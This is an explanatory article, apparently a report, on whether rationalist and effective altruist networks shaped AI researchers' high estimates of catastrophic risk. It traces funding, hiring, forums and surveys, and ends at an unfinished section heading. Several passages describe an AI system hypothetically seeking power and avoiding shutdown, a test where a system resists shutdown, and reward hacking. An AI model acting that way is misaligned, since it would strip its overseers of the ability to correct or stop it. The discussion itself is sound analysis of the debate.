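# Rationalist and effective altruist influence on AI practitioners' estimates of catastrophic risk

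## Who are the rationalists and effective altruists, and what influence are they said to have?

The rationalist community and effective altruism are overlapping movements that developed in the 2000s, largely on the internet and around Oxford and San Francisco. Rationalists, who gather on the forum LessWrong and related blogs, want to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Both movements took an early interest in the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and people from both now work on AI safety at the companies that build the most powerful systems.

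Many AI practitioners, people who research or build AI systems for a living, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. A person's stated probability of such an outcome is called their p(doom), though people use the term for different outcomes and time spans. Some observers attribute the high estimates to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. They argue that practitioners adopted the same starting assumptions from these communities, so the practitioners' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

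### The rationalist community

The concern with AI is older than the community. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Around 2001 he also set up a mailing list, SL4, where other people's reasoning exasperated him. According to a history on LessWrong's wiki, he tried to teach his correspondents Bayes' theorem, failed, and went back to AI safety research. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, partly to find and train people who could do it. This is the community's own recollection, on a page that members edit. If it is accurate, AI was one of the reasons for creating the community.

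The teaching took the form of blog essays. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in early 2009 Yudkowsky started a new site, LessWrong, with his essays from the blog as its first material. The essays, which readers call the Sequences, cover probability, cognitive bias and how minds work, and the team behind LessWrong still recommends them to newcomers as the core text. The team says it wants members to hold true beliefs and reach their goals effectively, and that it is very fond of Bayes' theorem.

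Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence. A person starts with a prior, which is their credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) before considering a piece of evidence. They then multiply the prior odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees evidence three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false ends at odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. The same evidence moves someone who starts at 1% to only about 3%. Both people have applied the rule correctly, but they still disagree because their priors were different.

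The community grew partly through fiction, blogs and workshops. Yudkowsky published a fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in instalments between 2010 and 2015. A quarter of LessWrong's users said in a 2013 survey that they had found the site through it. Scott Alexander, an early contributor to the forum, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. The Center for Applied Rationality, a spin-off of MIRI, has run workshops in Berkeley since 2012. Many members live near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area, some in shared houses, and several leading AI companies have their offices there.

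In 2021 no single main topic accounted for more than 30% of posts on LessWrong. From April 2022 the number of posts on AI rose sharply while the number on rationality held steady, and AI took over much of the front page. The LessWrong team gives several reasons for the site's interest in AI. It says that AI and rationality are both about how minds work, that Yudkowsky's writings seeded the site, that many members wanted to improve the world and had become convinced years ago that AI mattered enormously, and that the people who maintain the site do so mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well.

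### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with charity. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance does not lessen the moral duty to help someone. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to find the charities that achieve the most per dollar. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with the physician Bernadette Young. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. That year the two Oxford groups voted to call their new umbrella organisation the Centre for Effective Altruism.

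Effective altruists look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Malaria meets these criteria, since GiveWell estimates that nets can save a child's life for about $5,500. Many members think the risk from AI does too. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, and by effective altruists' own count a few years ago, only a couple of hundred researchers were working to prevent one, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. Some members also hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, a view they call longtermism. On this view the stakes are even higher, because all future generations count too.

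Much of the theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who in 2002 defined existential risk as a threat that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism until the university closed the institute in April 2024. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for worrying about AI to a wide readership, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) discussed AI alongside other threats to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million to Bostrom's institute in 2018.

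The priorities of the movement's members have shifted with its theory, though unevenly. In the first survey of effective altruists, in 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that AI risk had caught up by 2024. Of roughly 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. People who described themselves as highly engaged with the movement, and people who put the long-term future first, rated AI higher than others did. Those who rated AI highly also tended to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. Yet in another 2024 sample, described in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, active effective altruists thought AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. The two results do not fully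 agree, and at the least they make it unsafe to assume that an effective altruist worries about AI above all else.

### How the two overlap, and the influence people ascribe to them

The rationalist movement offers a way of forming beliefs, and effective altruism offers a way of choosing what to do with one's time and money. A person can belong to one without the other, but the two movements share people, neighbourhoods and donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, has given to causes in both. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, LessWrong had received more than $1.5 million by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism.

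Both members and critics say this network has a large influence. Effective altruists say that people they inspired helped start the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI that try to keep AI systems under control. Critics see a wider reach. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treat both movements as part of an overlapping bundle of philosophies, including transhumanism, that they call TESCREAL. Reporters have described hundreds of millions of dollars going to sympathetic companies, laboratories and think tanks, and the movement's part in the OpenAI board's brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

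Most of the claimed influence is over money, jobs and institutions. It is harder to show that the movements also influence what practitioners believe, because a researcher can accept a grant or office space from a movement without adopting its view of the future.

### The argument about AI

Both communities spread the same basic argument. Developers train a modern AI system by reinforcing the behaviour they like, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so the system may end up pursuing aims that they did not intend and that their tests fail to reveal. The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people.

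The second half of the argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and freedom to act, and that a system can do little to pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, even if nobody had given it malice or a will to live. If it were also far more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to regain control. Effective altruists compare the position humans would then be in to that of chimpanzees today.

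People reject this argument at different steps. Some doubt that AI systems will pursue any goal so persistently. Others accept that training will go wrong but expect developers to notice and correct the failures while the systems are still weak. These two doubts, along with guesses about how fast AI will improve, explain much of the difference between low and high estimates of p(doom). Some people also count catastrophes that don't involve a runaway system, such as a terrorist using AI to design a biological weapon.

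### The estimates that need explaining

Some people who work or have worked in the AI industry give high estimates of catastrophic risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported his estimate in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* after he backed the warning of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods.

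Other people with comparable expertise give very different answers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk below 0.01%. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a range of 0% to 10%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of control within a hundred years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Technical knowledge alone does not lead everyone to a double-digit figure, so it needs explaining why so many prominent people at or near the leading labs arrive at one.

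### The shared-prior explanation and its rivals

The shared-prior explanation is the claim that practitioners' high estimates agree mainly because the practitioners inherited the same starting assumptions from one community, the overlapping network of rationalists and effective altruists. It implies that the estimates would be much lower or much more scattered without the network, which is a stronger claim than the widely accepted one that the network had some effect. Practitioners can pick up these assumptions from colleagues or books without joining the community. If the explanation is right, people's estimates should rise after they encounter the community's ideas, and researchers with the same technical knowledge but no such contact should give lower figures. Worried practitioners should also describe the same few scenarios, and their failed forecasts should err in the same direction.

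Selection could produce much the same pattern without any influence. People who already fear AI may join the community, seek jobs on safety teams or answer surveys about risk, while people who aren't worried stay away or leave. In that case, members should have been worried before they joined, and joining should have changed their views little. Selection, as well as influence, could explain why engaged effective altruists give AI risk high ratings, because members who disagree with a movement's priorities have less reason to stay engaged.

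A little evidence exists on what people believed before they joined, which helps to separate selection from influence. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of effective altruists said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, so a little under a quarter of the whole sample adopted that priority after joining. This is only modest evidence that selection is not the full explanation, because the survey could not reach people who had left, and changing cause is not the same as raising one's p(doom).

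Practitioners might also agree because they have seen the same facts. People at the labs watch new systems gain abilities, read the same test results and learn of the same failures, sometimes months before the public does. If common evidence explains the high figures, estimates should rise after alarming results and fall after reassuring ones, including among people outside the communities. Two researchers with the same access should also give similar figures, whether or not they have read LessWrong. But people seldom read evidence without assumptions. If an AI system resists shutdown in a test, one researcher will see a warning and another an artefact of the test, and the priors at issue may explain the difference.

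If practitioners reasoned independently, each would have judged the arguments separately and still reached a high estimate. This is a stronger condition than sharing evidence, because people with the same facts can also make the same mistake in interpreting them. People with no ties to the communities should then reach similar estimates by different routes, with different scenarios in mind and errors in different directions. Such agreement would carry the most weight, just as matching accounts from two witnesses are more convincing if the witnesses have never met.

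These explanations can all be partly true of the same person. A student who is already uneasy about AI may join a reading group, adopt its assumptions, get a job at a lab and see results there that would have worried anyone. The dispute is over how much each step contributed to the person's final risk estimate.

Influence on a belief does not by itself show that the belief is false. Most people who think that smoking causes cancer, for example, are right even though they took it on someone else's word. If practitioners took their priors from the rationalists and effective altruists, an outsider should count fewer separate judgments behind the high estimates, but the danger could still be as great as the practitioners say.

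## How did the communities' ideas and people reach the AI labs?

Rationalists and effective altruists reached the AI labs as investors, advisers and employees, and the labs' own researchers read and write on the communities' forums. Many records document these contacts, but few show how the contacts affected anyone's p(doom).

The fear of losing control of machines is older than the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines grew more capable. Engineers could have picked up the worry from Wiener or from films without meeting a rationalist. The communities developed the fear into a detailed argument and later backed it with a great deal of money.

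### Founders and their backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Through that circle they met Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped start the conference. His fund became an early backer of DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn also invested. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these movements before turning against them, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Yudkowsky played an integral part in getting DeepMind founded and funded. Torres also says that Hassabis and Legg took the aim of building superintelligence from the movement. The Summit supports the claim about funding better than the claim about the aim, since both men already had plans for general AI when they arrived.

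Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced OpenAI more. Sam Altman recommended the book in a February 2015 blog post about the threat superhuman machines posed to humanity. That December, Altman, Elon Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* counts the "doomer" canon among Altman's reasons for founding OpenAI. Altman decided to build a superhuman machine, although some other readers of that canon wanted nobody to build one.

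In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, through which it hoped to improve OpenAI's work on safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were already its technical advisers. The grant therefore strengthened an existing relationship and cannot have been what first made either man worry about AI.

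Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026), several former employees said the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism and later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in April 2022.

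This money mattered most while Anthropic was small. By the time the company went public in November 2026, its largest private investors included venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Shultz (2026) in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

Torres makes a much larger claim than these records can support. In the discussion with Hendrix, Torres argued that the profit motive explains at most half of the behaviour of AI companies, and that without the movements' ideas almost nobody would now be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. We cannot test what would have happened without those ideas. The founding stories support the narrower conclusion that a few people with ties to the communities helped decide who could afford to start a lab. The thousands of people those labs later hired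 may have joined for quite different reasons.

### From reading group to safety team

A student can go from a campus reading group to a lab in a few years. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours has long ranked AI among the most pressing problems, and in March 2025 it made AGI its main focus. University groups introduce students to the argument for worrying about AI, and fellowships train them to do safety research. In MATS, one of the largest fellowships, newcomers work under experienced safety researchers for several months.

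The jobs at the end of this path have become very attractive for their pay alone. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* puts starting pay for technical safety research at around $1 million a year, including equity, at some employers. Working on a safety team is therefore weaker evidence that someone fears an AI catastrophe than it was ten years ago.

Reading groups may lead people to adopt a prior without examining it. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that participants may skim the material and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments, in some cases despite noticing that they are confused. A student who does this could bring an unexamined estimate to a first job at a lab. However, the essay is a warning from within the field and does not establish how often this happens.

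Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, reached Anthropic through philanthropy. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in early 2019 (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*) and eventually led its Worldview Investigations team, which examined the beliefs behind the foundation's choice of causes, especially those about AI. An early summary of the hypotheses about AI was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wrote long reports on when transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it would improve, how much it might speed up economic growth, and whether it might seize power. In November 2025 Carlsmith left for Anthropic to help design the character of the company's AI, Claude, and the document that sets out Claude's values.

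Carlsmith brought a funder's conclusions to a lab, having written many of them himself. The foundation's team had wanted a thoughtful person with no confidence in its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the mistake. Carlsmith concedes that the team expected most of its potential audience not to engage that deeply. Someone who did would hold an estimate that came from the community and had also survived examination, so where a belief came from is a poor guide to how much thought went into it.

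The labs also attracted people who were already worried. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many effective altruists went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do humanity great good or great harm. Hiring can reinforce this pattern. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees and leaders. Zarkesh worked there from October 2024 to 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team.

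Ivan Vendrov, an earlier employee, remembers something similar in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026). A recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to donations and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov could not tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and said yes. At lunch, someone once remarked that everybody was there out of worry about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them thought the technology was cool and wanted to build cool things with it, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on. Vendrov wrote these scenes down from memory years later, so they are weak evidence about the company as a whole. They suggest that staff expected one another to be worried, but that some were there for other reasons even when the office held about forty people.

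### Forums and research agendas

Safety researchers built much of their intellectual life outside universities. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists since the late 2000s, writes in *EA Safety* (2026) that their scene grew from a blog into a powerful set of institutions, and that he now takes seriously people he once thought he could ignore. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building a system separate from academia, researchers worried about existential risk avoided its problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

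LessWrong and its technical companion, the Alignment Forum, are part of that system. Lab staff can publish there within days and get comments from strangers as well as colleagues. Google DeepMind's safety team posted a summary of its recent work on the Alignment Forum in August 2024, and Carlsmith posted his essay about moving to Anthropic on LessWrong. A researcher who posts on these forums has encountered the communities' ideas, but posting does not commit anyone to a particular p(doom), and people also use the forums to attack the standard arguments.

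Researchers who never visit the forums have met the same ideas in more technical language. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out five problems for machine-learning researchers:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success
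- supervising systems when human feedback is scarce or expensive
- letting systems explore without doing damage
- keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects several of these problems to older worries about superintelligence. It links harmful side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at everyone else's expense, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking. According to the paper, effective altruism gave the field a moral reason to connect abstract dangers with technical problems. But an engineer may work on reward hacking just because it ruins products. The 2016 agenda let people join the research without accepting the argument about extinction, so its spread is a poor measure of how many people believed that argument.

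The same paper reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 publications. AI safety researchers tended to collaborate with each other, as did AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination. The links between the two fields were fragile. This separation can let mistakes last longer, because the people most likely to object are seldom involved in the work.

Some of the communities' concepts also affected how labs operated. Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spread. While OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research openly, Amodei was pressing for information-hazard reviews and making many of his team's code repositories and chat channels private, according to a report by The Information that appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Before OpenAI began training GPT-3,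 its 2020 language model, Amodei's safety team feared that the system might reach AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

GPT-3 fell far short of AGI. The shared-prior explanation predicts errors in this direction, but a single false alarm is weak evidence. A careful team with no ties to the communities might also have checked.

### Forecasts and prizes

Forecasting projects bring estimates of AI progress and risk to decision-makers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records, says that its research has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems, but that it can share few details. If so, forecasts from this network have affected company rules, which is different from changing what individual researchers believe.

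Prize competitions have paid people to argue about estimates of AI risk. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund published its estimate that, if people built AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. It offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its view. The fund collapsed two months later, along with Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

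Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, and the other to an essay rejecting a popular analogy between human evolution and a sudden loss of control over AI. Both essays disputed arguments for alarm, though a published starting figure may well anchor contest entrants.

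Not all forecasters who spend years among people worried about AI become worried themselves. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. A critic on the EA Forum complained that people less worried about risk should not join projects like Epoch AI and then use what they learned to speed up AI. Another forum contributor, who disagrees with most members about slowing AI down, still identifies as an effective altruist and says that slowing AI has become something like a "sacred" value. Both posts suggest strong social pressure over what to do about AI, but both concern people who resisted it.

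### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined these routes together in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They asked how people around AI safety build and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational practices. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

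The study is an ethnography, a close description of a group's practices based on observation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises it as a study of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four sites where the community passes on its ideas:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
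- AI safety research
- prize competitions

They argue that these activities strengthen one another, and illustrate this with an invented student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads forum posts about making such models safer, and then realises that the community behind all these decisions is also influencing how industry, universities and governments think about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that the study also found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which could leave the community with too narrow a range of views. At a workshop co-hosted by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed also argued that the overlap in members' beliefs had made the community's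 field-building enviably effective.

The study describes a system that could transmit a prior about catastrophic risk. However, an ethnography of shared practices cannot establish what a particular engineer would have believed without that system, and the study's invented student cannot replace a record of a real person's p(doom) before and after joining. The team also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so the study does not compare engineers who passed through these institutions with similar engineers who did not.

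Ahmed's own anecdotes suggest that people could have contact with the communities without sharing their beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Others, Ahmed said, wore effective altruist merchandise but said they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas.

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors said they had gathered work that was having trouble getting published elsewhere, partly because earlier reviewers had thought it too negative or too general. Ahmed openly criticizes what they call the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety. The study's description of forums and careers may still be accurate, but sympathetic reviewers were less likely to question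 what it proves.

Interviews with 17 AI safety experts suggest that the community does not hold a single view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) says the interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and asking them not to defer does not remove the influence of what they learned from others years before.

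The ideas have spread far beyond these four sites. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that people from AI safety have made up about a fifth of *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI, and says that philanthropists have paid for journalism fellowships in major newsrooms. Researchers who have never visited LessWrong may have absorbed its arguments from the news, so they are not a clean comparison group for researchers who have visited it.

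### Anthropic in late 2026

Nolan reports that Anthropic's early employees came mostly from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists. The company now employs more than 5,000 people, so those early hires can be only a small part of the workforce, though they may still hold much of the power. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

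The company has also lost allies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned two months earlier, spoke to them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking stands that harmed its own interests and building a relatively strong safety culture, but he considers that culture inadequate.

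Zarkesh traces the dispute to the reasoning behind Anthropic. If its staff believe that the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research that made AI more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and Zarkesh writes that it eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Opponents and defenders of this strategy can agree about how likely a catastrophe is but disagree about whether someone worried about it should join the race.

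Anthropic speaks more freely about AI's dangers than about effective altruism. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still committed to putting safety and humans at the centre while maximising the benefits of AI. When WIRED asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it, did not identify with the term and thought it a little outdated. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, burner2, a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum, accused the company of playing down the relationship. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists.

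OpenAI CEO Sam Altman once called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement", *The Wall Street Journal* reported after the company's board briefly removed him in 2023.

Executives have good reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the movement's reputation, and in September 2026 the Trump administration made it a political target. Nolan and Forlini quote the Department of War's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism," and describe the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to regulation. A company under that pressure might disown the label whether or not its staff hold the movement's beliefs, while critics have an interest in applying it widely. Use of the label is therefore less informative than records of who funded whom and who worked where.

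### Is effective altruism too close to the industry?

Some critics now argue that the influence runs from the companies to the movement. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

Members of the movement have described how money could create such a dependence. Effective altruism ranked AI safety as a top cause, so its followers took jobs at AI companies. Some of those companies became enormously valuable, and their newly rich employees now donate to effective altruist organisations, some of which evaluate or oversee the same companies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticises the movement more broadly, saying that its money increasingly goes to other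 effective altruists. Shultz adds that the flotation made many Anthropic employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement into billionaires and multimillionaires.

When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he accepted equity in the company, promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, and admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of his essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why he felt comfortable with this. The reader argued that someone whose work might reveal that further training was unsafe should not stand to lose huge sums by reporting it.

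The recent departures and protests count against the strongest version of this criticism, since many people from the safety community have attacked Anthropic in public. A financial tie would also usually give people a reason to play down the danger from their own company's product. It could make them too tolerant of a risky strategy or too hopeful about their own lab, but it does not easily explain why they would give a high p(doom). Some critics reply that talk of catastrophe makes the technology look impressive and attracts investors. The company would have that motive even if nobody had learned the fear from effective altruists.

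### What the contacts did to people's estimates

Working inside a lab can change what people believe. The *Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), reports that Dario Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, and that these have established a "constellation of beliefs" in the company. Vendrov remembers doubting Anthropic's approach but being unable to win any of the arguments about it. After leaving, Zarkesh talked to hundreds of people outside the company and was surprised by how far his perspective shifted. Both men changed their minds about Anthropic, but neither account gives a p(doom) before and after. Still, the accounts make it plausible that a new employee with no link to effective altruism could adopt a shared outlook at work. Because Amodei had ties to the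 movement, such an employee might pick up its assumptions secondhand.

Companies with weaker ties to the communities offer a rough comparison. The chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir have criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly, according to 凤凰网. They complained that he holds too much power, is too pessimistic about AI's risks, or exaggerates the dangers of models that anyone can download. Yann LeCun, who gives one of the lowest estimates, worked at Meta for years. The shared-prior explanation predicts that people at these companies would be less worried about AI risk than people at labs with closer ties to the communities.

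Several other explanations do too. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, and Meta has released downloadable models of its own. People who fear AI may avoid companies whose leaders dismiss their fears. Chief executives' public remarks are also weak evidence of what their researchers believe, and views vary considerably within the labs that have strong ties to the movements. At Anthropic, Benjamin Mann's range of risk estimates starts at zero, and Torres told Hendrix of contacts at DeepMind who work on narrow technical problems and reject the movements' worldview.

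People with no connection to the labs are alarmed too. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most of them have presumably never attended a reading group, though many will have seen warnings from people who have.

A better test would be to ask new recruits at several companies for their estimates before their first day and again a year later, and to record which of them already knew the communities' arguments. If estimates rose only at the labs with strong ties to the communities, influence at work would be the more likely explanation. If recruits to those labs arrived with high estimates that barely changed, the labs would mainly be hiring people who were already worried, and researchers would have to look for influence in what the recruits had read and whom they had met before they applied.

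## How did stating a p(doom) become a habit, and what does the number mean?

Comparing recruits' estimates before and after a year at a lab would work only if the recruits could put a number on their worry and all meant the same thing by it. Many rationalists and effective altruists can quickly name a number because they practise estimating probabilities for everyday questions, but getting people to mean the same thing by it has proved much harder.

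### Belief as probability

Rationalists treat a belief as a probability. They might say there is a 60% chance that they will come to a party, where most people would say "probably". A p(doom) is the same kind of statement about a much larger event. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a person who gives 20% is 20% confident that doom will happen, not claiming that it has followed in a fifth of similar cases.

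Numbers make some contradictions easier to notice. Nobody can consistently put human extinction at 15% and existential catastrophe of any kind at 10%, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Numbers also let people update by Bayes' theorem. If someone at 10% reads about an alarming test result but thinks the result was equally likely whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, they should stay at 10%.

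Forecasters test themselves by checking their calibration. If a well-calibrated person gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten of them will happen. Many tournaments also use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A person who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 if they say 20%, 0.18 if they say 5% and 0.25 if they say 50%, so they do best on average by stating what they believe.

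Betting applies the same discipline with money at stake. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance should accept a bet on it at anything better than four to one. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests that the traders together think it about 20% likely.

All these checks fail for human extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecast or collect the winnings, so a contract that paid out on extinction would be nearly worthless whatever traders believed. Someone worried about extinction can instead take money now and promise to repay more later if humanity survives, but the terms of that bet also depend on interest rates and trust.

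Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions: define the outcome objectively, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory test if the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives. People can observe whether those happen and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. A record on shorter-term or smaller questions is the closest available substitute for a track record on p(doom), although skill at those questions may not carry over to estimating p(doom).

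People want the number anyway because they can use it to compare ways of spending time and money. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average. Effective altruists use similar calculations to choose causes. Yudkowsky tied his estimate to a decision years before the term p(doom) caught on. He said in an online discussion with the novelist Greg Egan that the chance of badly made AI wiping people out was easily above 10%, and that if it were under 1%, he would put AI aside until people had dealt with more realistic dangers.

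### How the term spread

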